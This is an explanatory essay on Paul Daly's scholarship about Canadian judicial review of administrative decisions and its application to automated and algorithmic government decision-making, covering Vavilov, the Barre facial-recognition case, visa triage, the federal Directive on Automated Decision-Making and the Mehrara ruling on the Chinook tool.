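# Paul Daly on reasons, Vavilov reasonableness review and explainable algorithmic decisions

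## The Vavilov test and Daly's concern about opaque decisions

Paul Daly holds a research chair in administrative law and governance at the University of Ottawa. Administrative law governs how ministers, agencies and tribunals use the powers that legislatures give them. Daly has written about the courts' role in it in books, articles and his blog, Administrative Law Matters. In 2020, Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council agreed to fund his project on machine learning in public administration. The University of Ottawa noted that he also brought experience as a data-analytics entrepreneur to the subject.

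In *Artificial Administration* (2020), Daly described the project's central question as when officials may properly rely on machines to make, or help make, decisions that affect Canadians. Canadian courts already require officials to justify many of their decisions to the people they affect. Daly asks whether a decision made partly or wholly by software can still meet that requirement.

### Judicial review, the record and the duty to give reasons

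An administrative decision can be a letter from a benefits agency, a town by-law or a tribunal ruling. *The Standard of Review* (2019), a plain-language summary by Supreme Court of Canada staff, notes that most legal decisions that affect people are of this kind. A person who thinks such a decision is unlawful can ask a court for judicial review. The court examines whether the decision-maker acted lawfully, reasonably and fairly, without deciding the matter afresh. If it finds a serious fault, it normally sends the case back to the decision-maker, who may reach the same result after correcting the fault. In July 2026, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Democracy Watch v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026) that Parliament cannot use a statute to stop courts from reviewing whether public authorities acted within the law.

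The reviewing court works from the record, meaning the material that was before the decision-maker, and the parties cannot normally add to it. There are narrow exceptions. A party may file a sworn statement giving neutral background, and the Federal Court of Appeal also allows one showing that the decision-maker had no evidence for a key finding. The court does not admit new evidence on the issue itself. This matters for automated systems because the official who used one may never have had a record of how it works.

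Fairness requires reasons only in some cases. The leading case is *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999), which concerned a woman with Canadian-born children whom the government had ordered deported. She asked, on humanitarian and compassionate grounds, for permission to apply for immigration from inside Canada. Officials refused without a hearing or formal reasons. The Supreme Court listed the factors that determine how much procedure a person is owed: the nature of the decision, the statutory scheme, the importance of the matter to the person, the person's legitimate expectations, and the decision-maker's own choices of procedure. Officials tend to owe written reasons when the person had a right to take part in the process, would be seriously affected by a refusal, or has a right of appeal. The decision-maker in *Baker* had also relied on irrelevant stereotypes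 and disregarded relevant evidence. A court can detect such faults only if it can see some of the reasoning.

### Reasonableness review under Vavilov

Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 to parents who were, unknown to him, Russian intelligence agents living under false names. In 2014 the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate because she concluded that he fell under a statutory exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. The Supreme Court found her interpretation unreasonable in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), and seven of the nine judges used the case to restate how courts should review administrative decisions. Reasonableness is now the usual standard. Courts depart from it where the legislature has provided otherwise, or where a question, such as a constitutional one, needs a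 single correct answer.

The person challenging a decision bears the burden of showing a shortcoming serious and central enough that the decision lacks the required justification, transparency and intelligibility. Minor missteps are not enough, and the *Vavilov* majority warned judges against a line-by-line hunt for errors. Within days, in *The Vavilov Framework II* (2019) on Administrative Law Matters, Daly found the judgment ambiguous about whether officials must clear a high bar of justification or judges should look only for serious faults. He thought the second reading fitted the judgment better. In an update, he added that requiring a decision to be justified is more demanding than the older test of whether it fell within a range of acceptable outcomes. The difference is large for machine-made decisions, because software may produce acceptable outcomes quite reliably without producing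 a justification for any of them.

The judge begins with the decision-maker's reasons and reads them with "respectful attention". She does not first work out her own answer and measure the decision-maker's against it. She also may not write better reasons on the decision-maker's behalf. Even a justifiable outcome cannot stand if the decision-maker reached it on an improper basis.

The common law used to require much less of officials. Daly opened his 2024 series of posts on responsive reasons with *The Traditional Position*, which describes the test from the English Wednesbury case. Under that test, a court would set aside a decision within an official's statutory authority only if it was too absurd for any sensible person to defend. In the next post, *Evolution*, he illustrates the change with the case of the tennis player Novak Djokovic. Australia's immigration minister had an extremely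 broad power to cancel visas, but still gave ten pages of reasons for cancelling Djokovic's. The court upheld the decision in large part because those reasons dealt with the evidence and his lawyers' main arguments. Daly remarks that a few generations ago it would have been unthinkable for the minister to give any reasons.

Two kinds of fundamental flaw can make a decision unreasonable. One is incoherent reasoning. The judge must be able to trace a line of analysis from the evidence to the conclusion. She may be unable to do so if the reasoning is circular or relies on a false dilemma, an unfounded generalisation or an absurd premise. She may also be unable to understand, even with the record, how the official reasoned on a critical point. Reasons that repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and then state a result seldom help her follow the reasoning.

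The other flaw is that the law and the facts cannot support the decision. The majority called the relevant law and facts "constraints" and listed the usual ones: the governing statute, other law, the principles of statutory interpretation, the evidence, the parties' submissions, the body's past practice, and the effect on the individual. An official with wide discretion also acts unreasonably if she fetters it by applying a policy so rigidly that she never considers the individual case.

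According to Daly's *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov* (2025), most of the litigation now concerns these constraints. He argues that they are objective, so the court decides for itself whether a constraint bears on the case, then checks whether the official's reasons deal with it. In Mason (2023), a tribunal had held that a man could be barred from Canada for "acts of violence" with no link to national security. He had argued that on this reading even a bar fight could lead to deportation, and the tribunal did not address this. The Supreme Court found the decision unreasonable, partly because of that omission. In a case about Canada Post's duty to inspect its letter carriers' routes, by contrast, an appeals officer had worked through the text, context and purpose of the provision, and the Court upheld his decision. Daly concludes that officials earn deference by giving reasons,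 and that a court has nothing to defer to where they have given none on a relevant point. If he is right, a bare score or refusal from a machine attracts no deference on the points it leaves unexplained, however accurate the system may be.

Daly has developed responsiveness to the parties further than any other part of the test. Officials show that they have listened mainly through their reasons, so those reasons have to address the central issues the parties raised, though not every argument. In his post on Canada and Ireland in *Responsive Reasons in Administrative Law* (2024), Daly separates whether the decision-maker responded to the relevant point at all from whether the response was adequate. He treats the first as a yes-or-no question that a judge can settle without considering the merits. The second takes judgement, although boilerplate is easy to reject because a statement that the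 official has considered all the evidence does not show that she did.

Daly defends the requirement in *Is this Doctrinal Development Justifiable?* (2024), the last post of the series. He argues that it treats people as rational agents who take part in a decision rather than merely undergo it, makes officials address every relevant point, and makes unwelcome decisions easier to accept. He also argues that it probably improves accuracy, because an official who must answer an argument may notice a flaw in her first instinct, and that it leaves the merits to the official. The accuracy argument is plausible, but Daly gives no measurements to support it. The yes-or-no question also requires judgment, since a judge must first decide which points were relevant, and lawyers can disagree about that.

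The more a person stands to lose, the fuller the explanation must be. If a decision threatens someone's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood, the official must explain why it best reflects what the legislature intended. Daly cites Alsaloussi (2020), in which a man's passport services were suspended for three years over fairly minor misconduct, and the Federal Court wanted an assessment of his own circumstances. An official who departs from a long-standing practice must also explain why. Officials with broad powers face a less demanding standard. When the federal cabinet approved a railway project at the end of a lengthy process, the Federal Court of Appeal did not insist on more extensive reasons.

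A court can also review a decision made without formal reasons, where the law did not require any. It looks for the rationale in the record as a whole, as a Manitoba court did with a minister's decision in a case described by Canada Regulatory Review. The Vavilov majority accepted that without reasons the analysis will perhaps inevitably focus on the outcome. Daly saw a risk that a judge who has only the outcome to review may start asking whether she agrees with it. Where the law did require reasons, the decision will generally fail if they omit the rationale for an essential element and the judge cannot infer it from the record. In *Canadian Labour Law after Vavilov*, Daly even describes a "de facto requirement" for labour relations bodies to give reasons.

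### Artificial administration and the problem of opacity

Daly set out his concern about machines in *Big Data in Public Administration*, an April 2019 post on Administrative Law Matters, and then in the paper *Artificial Administration* (2019). He posted the paper's abstract that November, a few weeks before the Supreme Court decided Vavilov. Canadian law had emphasized justification, transparency and intelligibility since the Dunsmuir case of 2008, but Vavilov strengthened Daly's argument by making the official's reasons the starting point of review.

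Artificial administration is Daly's term for government decision-making in which information technology replaces or displaces human decision-makers. He borrows the technical part of the definition from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who describes a combination of technology and process that mines a large volume of data for patterns, turns the patterns into predictions and applies them to new data. The word "displaces" covers cases where an official still signs every letter but has handed much of the judgement to a score.

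Daly does not object to algorithms as such. An algorithm is a recipe, and his example is the admissions policy of his children's primary school in Cambridge. Children in care come first, then children in the catchment area with a sibling at the school, then other groups, with straight-line distance settling ties. A disappointed parent can read the policy and see which rule excluded her child. By 2020 Canadian departments had moved well beyond rules like these. The federal employment department used a risk-scoring algorithm to investigate overpaid benefits, and the press had reported on an immigration system, built from thousands of past applications, that would recommend acceptance or refusal.

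Daly explains what is different about machine learning using three layers of opacity described by Paul Dourish, a scholar of computing. The first is trade secrecy, which keeps private firms' algorithms out of public view. The second is expertise, because only a small professional class can read an algorithm even when its owner discloses it. The third is the nature of the model. On Dourish's account, nobody can reveal what a machine-learning system has learned, because it has learned only "inexpressible commonalities in millions of pieces of training data". Daly calls machine learning "deliberately opaque", but that description fits only trade secrecy. The distinction matters in court because a judge can order disclosure and an expert witness can interpret code, but neither will produce a line of reasoning if the model never contained one in a form that people can follow.

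Daly wrote in his abstract that neural networks "defy explanation and justification in conventional terms". A neural network is a model made of many simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the units' numerical weights until the model's outputs fit past examples. If an immigration department trained one on old visa files and it gave a new applicant a low score, an engineer with access could rerun the calculation and get the same number. That would prove that the system had worked as built, but it would not tell the applicant which facts counted against her under which legal criterion.

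Daly describes a conflict between technologists who trust correlation and lawyers who insist on causation. His post quotes a 2008 Wired article by Chris Anderson, who argued that with enough data nobody need ask why people do what they do. But an official who refuses a visa because she fears the applicant will overstay has to say what in the applicant's file supports that fear. It may be true, and even useful to know, that people with similar files have tended to overstay, but that is a fact about other people. The official would still have to address the applicant's own evidence, such as a letter from an employer sent to show that she had a job to return to.

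The contrast between officials and algorithms is a little too sharp. Human officials also rely on correlations constantly, whenever they use a risk category or a rule of thumb, and nobody can inspect an official's brain either. A court reviews the justification the official wrote down. A decision that uses an opaque model can therefore still be reviewable if a person treats the model's output as one piece of information, considers the file and gives reasons that respond to it. But people may not do this in practice. Daly points to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation instead of exercising independent judgement, and warns that humans who are in the loop in theory may come to depend on tools they do not understand. Their written reasons may then seem adequate even if they had little to do with the result.

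Daly's 2020 project description discusses a further difficulty, the fettering of discretion. Officials may adopt detailed guidelines to treat like cases alike, but they must normally listen to someone who asks for an exception. The freedom to adopt guidelines seems to favour automation where applications arrive in large numbers, because people could design the process and leave a machine to run it. The duty to listen is harder to meet with a learned model. An applicant can read a written policy and say why it should not apply to her. To do the same with a learned model, Daly argues, she would have to be able to understand the technology, and the official would have to understand it too and have the skill and authority to modify it where necessary. Few front-line officials are likely to have that understanding, skill and authority.

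Despite these concerns, Daly saw benefits in the technology. Even in 2019, before he grew more optimistic about generative AI, he accepted that automated systems could cut costs and reduce the influence of human bias. His abstract says that he identified conditions in which they would be an appropriate addition to government's tools. The fettering example suggests that such conditions might include a large volume of similar cases, a real chance to contest the output, and an official able to depart from it.

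Daly also wanted technologists to adapt. He argued that most of the tension comes from opacity, so designers who built systems capable of satisfying the legal norms would find it much easier to bring them into government. He did not think existing instruments had settled how to do this. He found the Directive on Automated Decision-Making skeletal. The Directive is the federal government's internal policy, and it scales its requirements to a system's assessed impact. He thought engineers should care about lawyers' norms because the norms reflect concern and respect for people, have lasted through earlier changes in government, and make the public more likely to trust systems built around them. He added that decisions made in disregard of administrative law "will simply be unlawful". He expected the two ways of thinking to adapt rather than break down, though he admitted in a footnote that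 this was an educated guess.

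## Facial recognition and visa triage: what judicial review catches and misses

By 2023 Daly could test his worry about opacity against real examples. *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, a May 2023 extract from his article in the Australian Journal of Administrative Law, begins its discussion of the courts with Barre, a refugee case he regards as a success for judicial review. It then turns to Canada's automated sorting of visa applications, where he doubts that a judge would ever learn how the software had affected the result.

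### Barre: a fault visible in the reasons

Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh told Canada's refugee tribunal, the Refugee Protection Division, that they had fled Somalia in fear of Al-Shabaab and other militant groups. Neither had Somali identity documents, but the tribunal believed them and accepted Barre's claim in 2017 and Hosh's in 2018. In October 2020 the public safety minister asked the tribunal to cancel their refugee status, alleging that they were Kenyans who had entered Canada on study permits under other names. The evidence included photo comparisons of each woman with a Kenyan student.

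The women suspected that the border agency had found the matches with facial recognition software from Clearview AI. They argued that such software is unreliable for Black women and cited Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study, Gender Shades. Gender Shades tested how well software classifies a person's gender, and found that it misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. This gave the women reason to suspect that face-matching software was also unreliable, but the study did not measure how often such software is wrong.

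The minister cited the Privacy Act in refusing to explain how the comparisons were made, and the tribunal accepted the refusal. It noted that Clearview had stopped offering its services in Canada in July 2020 and concluded that the border agency would certainly not have used a banned app. It then found "great similarities" between Hosh and one of the students, made a similar finding about Barre, and cancelled both women's status.

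In *Barre v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), Justice Avvy Go of the Federal Court set the decision aside. The dates were enough to defeat the tribunal's point about Clearview. The women said the agency had collected the photographs in 2016 and 2017, years before the company withdrew, and the tribunal had never asked when the agency made the comparisons. The Privacy Act did not support the decision either, because the subsection the tribunal cited covers information gathered by the federal police while working for a province, and nothing suggested that they had been involved. Go also found it curious that the minister relied on a privacy statute when the only personal information disclosed so far was about the two students.

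At the hearing, the government's lawyer made the better argument that the common law protects investigative methods. Go rejected it because the tribunal had not relied on it, and under Vavilov a lawyer cannot supply new reasons later.

The tribunal also gave thin reasons for its findings about the faces. It did not identify the similarities between Hosh and the student or explain which similarities went beyond features common to their ethnic heritage. For Barre, it admitted that it could not compare the ears and hair, then relied on the nose, mouth and eyes. It also ignored evidence that the students might be separate people who were still in touch with their colleges, including an email in which one deferred her studies. Go held that findings with such serious consequences needed fuller reasons.

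The judge could decide these issues without examining any software. She reasoned that if software had made the match, the photographs might be unreliable, and if an analyst had made it, the tribunal should still have asked how before admitting the evidence. The tribunal's error was the same either way, and she could identify it by comparing the women's objections with the tribunal's answer. She sent the case back to a new panel but declined to declare that the women were Somali. The court never found out whether the agency had used facial recognition, and the new panel could still cancel the women's status again if it could justify doing so.

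Daly calls this judicial review "operating as it should". He is right about the result, but the women could guess where the photographs came from because they had seen them. Many people affected by software lack that advantage. Even with it, an applicant's guess may not help. In another case before the Federal Court, the minister maintained that the evidence came from internal government records, and the tribunal had no evidence that either the immigration department or the border agency had used facial recognition. CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, accuses both of deliberately withholding information about facial recognition from courts and applicants.

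The Federal Court dealt with part of this problem in Ali (2024), another case about a refugee whom the government believed to be a Kenyan student. The government's lawyer told the tribunal that officials had found and compared the photographs manually. Justice Battista held that this unsworn assurance was not enough. Because the man stood to lose so much and had so little recourse, fairness entitled him to meaningful disclosure of where the photographs came from and how officials had compared them. The tribunal could not rely on the photographs to end his refugee status without allowing their reliability to be tested. Ali therefore goes beyond Barre, where the main fault was in the reasons. Someone refused a visitor visa usually has less at stake, so a court might order less disclosure.

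### Visa triage: influence outside the record

The immigration department uses software to sort applications for temporary residence visas and sponsorship. The software automatically approves the simplest files for eligibility and sends more complex ones to officers. According to Daly, it produces only positive decisions, so every refusal comes from a person. This is in many ways a sensible safeguard, but it also makes the software's effect hard to review.

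Applicants whom the system approves have no reason to sue, so no judge examines how it chose their files. If the system favoured some group without good reason, the applicants left waiting for an officer would lose out, and they would be unlikely to know why.

If an officer refuses one of the harder files and the applicant seeks judicial review, the record will contain the application, the supporting documents and perhaps some notes. It will not normally include the sorting rules, the data behind them or any measure of their error rate. The judge can check whether the officer dealt with the applicant's evidence, but not whether the sorting affected how the officer read it.

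Daly suspects that officers might come to recognise the features of simple files and look harder at the rest, perhaps even leaning towards refusal. He cites the department's own impact assessment of a triage tool to support this possibility, but he offers no evidence that officers have become stricter. He also says there is "no obvious trigger" for such a bias.

It would be difficult to find out whether the sorting makes officers stricter. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that officers used to refuse 20 of every 100 applications. The software now approves 60 simple ones, none of which an officer would have refused, and officers decide the other 40. If they keep the same standard, they will still refuse 20, but their refusal rate will rise from 20% to 50%. If they refuse 24 instead, four people have lost visas because of the sorting, and each of the 24 letters may still give a plausible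 reason. To detect the difference, someone would have to compare similar files from before and after the change, but a judge normally has only one file.

Daly draws two general limits of judicial review from examples like this. First, courts examine decisions that affect a person's rights, interests or privileges, so they will rarely consider software that only tells a regulator whom to investigate. Opening a file on someone does not trigger a duty of fairness. A court might step in if a pattern showed the regulator was targeting a particular group, but outsiders can seldom obtain the proof. Second, the record leaves out most of what a judge would need to know about how the officer and the machine worked together. Daly adds that judges may lack the expertise to use this information even if they had it.

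The third limit Daly identifies is the weakness of the remedies. His example is from 2020, when the pandemic disrupted school examinations and the English exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to produce A-level grades, on which university places depend. He argues that a student who challenged her grade could at best have won a declaration that Ofqual had acted unlawfully. Quashing the grade would have left her without one, and no court was likely to order a university to admit her, let alone a whole class of students.

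This may underrate what a lawsuit can do before it reaches a judge. Rebecca Williams, a professor of public law at Oxford, notes in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) that campaigners threatened legal action over the A-level algorithm and over a British tool for sorting visa applications. The government dropped both systems before a court heard either case. Public anger about the grades was intense, so the legal threat may not have been decisive. The next department to build such a system also had no ruling to follow.

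### The government's own explanation rule

Daly also considers whether legislation could fill the gaps, and finds little that would. A few Canadian and British statutes authorise automated decisions, mainly to answer the objection that an official has handed over a power that only a person may exercise, but the rest of administrative law still applies to those decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to some decisions based solely on automated processing. That right may not cover a system that leaves the final step to an officer, and national law can create exceptions. Daly reads the Regulation as giving no general right to an explanation of an individual decision, although Williams describes other scholars who read it more generously.

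In Canada, the main instrument is the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using an automated system. In the version that Daly describes, this is a questionnaire with 48 questions about risk and 33 about measures to reduce it. It covers the system's effects on people's rights, health and economic interests and on the sustainability of ecosystems, and assigns the system to one of four levels. Level I impacts are slight, brief and reversible; level II impacts are moderate, short-term and probably reversible; level III impacts are high, lasting and difficult to undo; and level IV impacts are very high and permanent.

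Software may decide alone at the lower levels, but at the higher levels people must intervene at specific points and make the final decision.

The April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to give a "meaningful explanation" of how and why they reached a decision. Under the earlier rules, on which Daly based his account, what counted as meaningful depended on the level. At level I, the department could publish answers to frequently asked questions about common results. At level II, a person refused a benefit or service could ask for an explanation. At levels III and IV, the department had to send an explanation with the refusal.

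A department can comply with the Directive by publishing a page of frequently asked questions about how a system generally works, and still lose in court. Vavilov may require an official who refuses an applicant to respond to the letter from her employer, which a general explanation does not address.

Some of Daly's criticisms have held up better than others. He objects that the duty to explain covers only negative decisions, so nobody has to account for an approval that resulted from bias. That is true of the individual explanations, though the published answers at level I cover common results, both positive and negative. He also argues that the emphasis on notice understates a person's right to respond. The 2023 text requires departments to announce, in plain language and through every channel they use to deliver the service, that a system will make all or part of a decision. An applicant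 who reads the announcement knows that software is involved, but not how it assessed her file.

Daly's complaint about the Directive's scope is partly out of date. He wrote that it covered only services to the public, but according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it now covers decisions about federal employees too. It also applies to systems that only support a human decision, so a department cannot avoid it by having officers make the refusals. Daly is still right that the Directive does not bind the provinces and that it was written for new systems. Under the guide, it applies to systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and departments must reassess them after significant changes.

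Daly uses Robodebt as an example of a system that the Directive's impact levels might misjudge. Under this Australian scheme, the government used automated income calculations to demand repayment of welfare benefits, often from people who owed nothing. Daly points out that a government can cancel a debt and refund the money. Because the consequences were reversible in that sense, the Directive might not have treated the scheme as high-impact or required a person to make the final decision. Nobody ran Robodebt through the Canadian questionnaire, and a careful official could have scored the harm to poor people's finances more severely. But the example does show a real weakness in the levels, because a debt that a department can easily cancel may still be very hard to live with until it does.

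The Directive also does little about automation bias among officials. In its third review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments test their models for bias before using them. Such a test might show that a model treats some applicants unfairly, but not whether officers defer to the model's output or judge the files it passes to them more harshly.

Daly's criticism remains strongest on enforcement. Departments are supposed to follow the Directive, but a person who receives no explanation cannot rely on the Directive in court as she could on a statute. In its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance and submit it before the system goes into use. This would make it harder for a department to overlook the rules,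 but one part of the government would still be reporting to another, with no role for the person affected.

Daly does not seem to have given up on the Directive as a practical tool. In *Administrative Law & AI @ Queen's Law* (2024), the outline for a class he taught, he asked students to judge how well the Directive secures accountability for two immigration systems: the analytics used on spousal applications and the Chinook processing tool.

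### A watchdog, or courts that adapt

In the last part of his 2023 article, Daly discusses a specialised watchdog that could help keep government technology lawful and moral. Such a watchdog has clear appeal in the visa example because it would not have to wait for a disappointed applicant to seek judicial review. It could look at approvals as well as refusals, compare similar files from before and after triage, and employ people who understand the models. It would need a legal right to the department's data and some power to make the department act on its findings. Without that power, it would share the Directive's main weakness.

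Lord Sales, a judge of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court, accepts that courts cannot solve the whole problem but argues in two lectures, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024) and *AI and Public Law* (2025), that they can do considerably more than they do now. English judicial review, like Canadian, relies mostly on written evidence and seldom hears experts. Sales thinks judges should order disclosure of a system's code where necessary, if need be only to a small group bound to secrecy. He also thinks they should hear experts from both sides under cross-examination. He admits that this would be slow and expensive.

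English public authorities owe the court a duty of candour, so they must volunteer relevant facts even when these hurt their case. Sales thinks that in cases about automated decisions this duty should begin before the claim does, because a claimant may otherwise be unable to show that she has an arguable case. He also thinks judges should be readier to extend the usual three-month deadline for bringing a claim. If there are signs that a system has gone wrong across many cases, he suggests shifting the burden to the authority to explain how it works and what results it produces.

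In his 2024 lecture, Sales went further, suggesting that if an authority cannot explain through evidence how its system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and have a human official retake it. He did not repeat this in 2025. Such a presumption would address Daly's worry about neural networks, since an authority could no longer benefit from its inability to explain them. It could also lead courts to set aside some sound decisions, such as a refusal that an officer had justified on grounds other than an opaque score.

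Sales proposes that courts use test cases or group claims to deal with errors repeated across thousands of files. They could also give an authority time to repair a generally effective system instead of making it scrap the system at once. He is wary of asking judges to decide whether a whole scheme carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness, because that could turn the case into a statistical exercise that courts are poorly equipped to handle.

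One of Sales's suggestions would fit badly with Canadian law. Because software may not produce reasons on the spot, he thinks courts should in principle be more willing to accept explanations given afterwards, provided they examine them carefully. In Barre, Justice Go would not let the government's lawyer repair the tribunal's reasoning afterwards, and that refusal was a large part of why the women won. A Canadian court could accept later evidence about how a system works without accepting later reasons for a decision, but the two would be hard to tell apart when the system's output was itself the main reason.

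Williams discusses a case in which judges did engage with the technology. A man named Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition to search crowds for people on a watchlist. The court heard that in deployments from 2017 to 2018 the system generated 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. Among the alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men, although the police said that one or two women with very generic features accounted for a number of the false matches. A police officer who reviewed the figures saw no sign of bias. A computer science professor replied that nobody could properly assess bias without knowing which faces the developer had used to train the system, and the developer had kept those details confidential.

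In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against the police. It said that judges should not decide between the experts, but Williams observes that it then did something very similar, and she doubts it could have avoided this. The alerts alone were not enough to test for bias, because the police had immediately deleted the data on everyone who passed the cameras without triggering one. Commercial secrecy did not excuse the police from their own legal duty to consider discrimination, which they could not leave to a supplier.

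Bridges makes Daly's doubts about judicial expertise look somewhat too pessimistic. Still, it was an easier case to bring than a challenge to visa triage would be, because the claimant attacked the use of the system as a whole and relied on human rights and equality statutes that made the police account for it. Williams expects ordinary judicial review to play a larger part in future, but she also suggests that a regulator could inspect a supplier's confidential data and give sound systems a "kitemark", a British mark of certified quality. Sales has raised the idea of an expert commission to which courts could refer questions about algorithms. Both proposals are fairly close to Daly's watchdog.

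To review triage as Sales and Williams hope, a court would need to know that software had sorted the file, what output the officer received, and which features made the file count as complex. It would also need the results of any tests for error or bias. To examine Daly's conjecture about stricter officers, it would need outcomes for comparable applicants before and after the system was introduced, including those the software approved. The department's published impact assessment may contain a little of this, but the court will see almost none of the rest unless the applicant persuades it that fairness requires disclosure.

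## The Mehrara case: reviewing a refusal without seeing the software

Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian citizen, applied for a permit to study for a Master of Global Management at Royal Roads University in Canada. Her son Mohammad applied for a visa to come with her. A visa officer refused both applications and noted that she had processed the file "with the assistance of Chinook 3+". Mother and son argued in court, among other things, that the government should have disclosed the material the Chinook software had produced. In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Justice Michael Battista of the Federal Court set the refusals aside but held that the government did not have to disclose any of that material.

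### What Chinook does

Canada's immigration department developed Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, in 2018 to handle a growing number of temporary residence applications. It displays information from the department's main case database in a form officers can read more quickly. In Module 3, an officer sees applicants' details in columns such as age and marital status, and she can open the application documents at the same time. She makes the decision in Module 4, which provides ready-made reasons for refusal that she can adapt to the applicant.

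Karas and Asadi (2026) report in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that the department maintains Chinook uses no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions. Daly agrees about the label, writing in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, his Administrative Law Matters post on the case, that the technology "probably should not be described as artificial intelligence".

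He seems right about the spreadsheet, but a simple tool can still affect a decision. An officer who relies on the columns may never open a letter that explains them. Bellissimo (2026), an immigration lawyer who has challenged Chinook in court, argues that such tools do far more than assist because they structure and filter what officers see.

### The refusal and the evidence

The officer did not believe that Mehrara would leave Canada after her studies, partly because of her family. Mehrara would be travelling with her son but without her spouse, and the officer thought this weakened her ties to Iran, especially given the country's social and economic situation. The officer did not explain why a woman who leaves her spouse at home has less reason to return because her son is with her. Battista, quoting an earlier ruling, noted that under this reasoning the department would in effect refuse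 anyone who brought a family member along.

The other ground for refusal was Mehrara's study plan. The officer noted that Mehrara was 38 and self-employed in "workshop management", and did not see a logical progression in her studies and career. The officer also found it unclear why someone with a business to maintain would choose to study. Mehrara's application had dealt with both points. She had a background in chemical engineering and had run a production business until the pandemic halted its operations. She wanted to establish a new workshop and described the skills in supply chains, project management and finance that she hoped to learn first. The officer had to explain why she preferred her own view to this evidence, but did not.

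Battista needed only the application and the officer's reasons to find the refusal unreasonable. Because the son's refusal depended on his mother's, Battista set both aside and sent the applications to a different officer. He did not have to decide whether the first officer missed the study plan because she was working from Chinook's columns or because she read it badly.

### The material the applicants wanted

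The applicants said the court could not properly review the decision without the officer's working notes, the Chinook spreadsheet and any risk indicators. They would normally have asked for these by a motion under Rule 17 of the court's immigration rules, which requires a tribunal to hand over all relevant documents in its possession. They thought a motion would be pointless because the department keeps none of this material. Battista ruled on the request as if they had brought a motion. Relevance depends on the errors an applicant alleges, and he thought their case was mainly about a mismatch between the evidence and the reasons.

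Working notes are reminders that an officer makes while handling a file. A Chinook manual compares them to a post-it note. Battista held that they cannot serve as reasons, because an officer writes them before she decides and her final notes replace them. He added that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to consider every thought an official had before deciding. His view is reasonable enough for a note that only reminds an officer to check a date, but it is less convincing for one that gives a ground for refusal she later left out, since that might show that the published reasons were not the real ones.

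The spreadsheet gathers the working notes, any risk indicators and other details of the application. Battista accepted evidence that everything in it except the working notes also appears in the main database. He found no evidence for the applicants' claim that it generated statistics of its own. Their expert witness, the immigration lawyer Will Tao, had admitted that he did not know whether Chinook still showed officers information about historical trends. Battista concluded that the omission raised no concern. That was a little hard on the applicants, because the department was much better placed than Tao to know what Chinook showed officers.

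The risk indicators, which warn officers about trends the department has detected, come closest to the machine learning that worried Daly in 2019. According to Tao's evidence, some come from the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which scans incoming applications for patterns associated with fraud, misrepresentation and other problems. Algorithms find those patterns by mining the department's past files. A risk assessment officer then decides whether to investigate, and the officer handling the application receives the results.

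Battista accepted that badly chosen indicators could bring bias into Chinook, although the applicants' own evidence described a firewall and a check for bias between the two systems. But he concluded that risk indicators had played no part in this refusal, because the database showed "N/A" for them on Mehrara's file and the officer testified that she did not know what they were. This ruling is easier to accept than the one on the spreadsheet because it rests on evidence about Mehrara's own file.

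### The fettering argument

The applicants also argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. Module 4 could have this effect, because an officer choosing from a menu of refusals might make the applicant's case fit one of them. The applicants relied on weaker points: the officer had not produced Chinook's user manuals, her affidavit resembled another officer's in a similar case, and by their calculation she had had little time to review the file.

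Battista called all this speculative, on the grounds that the missing manuals had no reasonable connection to the officer's ability to decide for herself and that a government lawyer might have suggested the same wording for both affidavits. The calculation rested on untested assumptions that the government disputed.

Battista thought the applicants' main concern was that the officer had not read everything. Courts presume that officials have considered all the evidence before them, and the applicants wanted the court to drop this presumption whenever an officer used Chinook. He refused, because officials would otherwise have to itemise and analyse every document. He added that the presumption should not be hard to overcome when the reasons ignore important evidence, and that an applicant does not need the whole file to overcome it.

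Battista ended by warning that the government's daily deletion of all material generated by its processing technology "may not reflect best practice". A record that was complete enough for Mehrara's case might not be in another, particularly if risk indicators were present. He wrote that the duty to justify public power would be hollow "without a basic understanding of how the exercise of that power ...".

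### Daly's disclosure rule

In his post, Daly reads the Mehrara judgment as entitling a person to know "not much at all" about the use of artificial intelligence in a decision about her. He draws from it the rule that a decision-maker need not give the court further details unless the reasons themselves indicate that officials used artificial intelligence or simpler automation, and used it in a way that calls the decision's reasonableness or fairness into question. The mention of Chinook in Mehrara's file met only the first condition, and Daly knew of no Canadian case that had met both.

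He finds this consistent with deliberative secrecy, the rule that shields an official's internal deliberations from the court unless there is some reason to suspect unlawfulness. A court can lift that secrecy, which became an issue in the later ARIHQ case about reasons written by generative AI. Battista himself relied on relevance and did not mention deliberative secrecy. The comparison works well for working notes, which record what an officer was thinking, but less well for a risk indicator, which is information someone else has given her.

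Daly's rule may also be slightly stricter than the judgment. Battista's example of a case that might need a fuller record involved risk indicators, which the department flags in its database even if the officer never mentions them in her reasons. An applicant who found a flag there and challenged its use from the start would have a better claim to disclosure than Mehrara did.

### From Haghshenas to "clear evidence"

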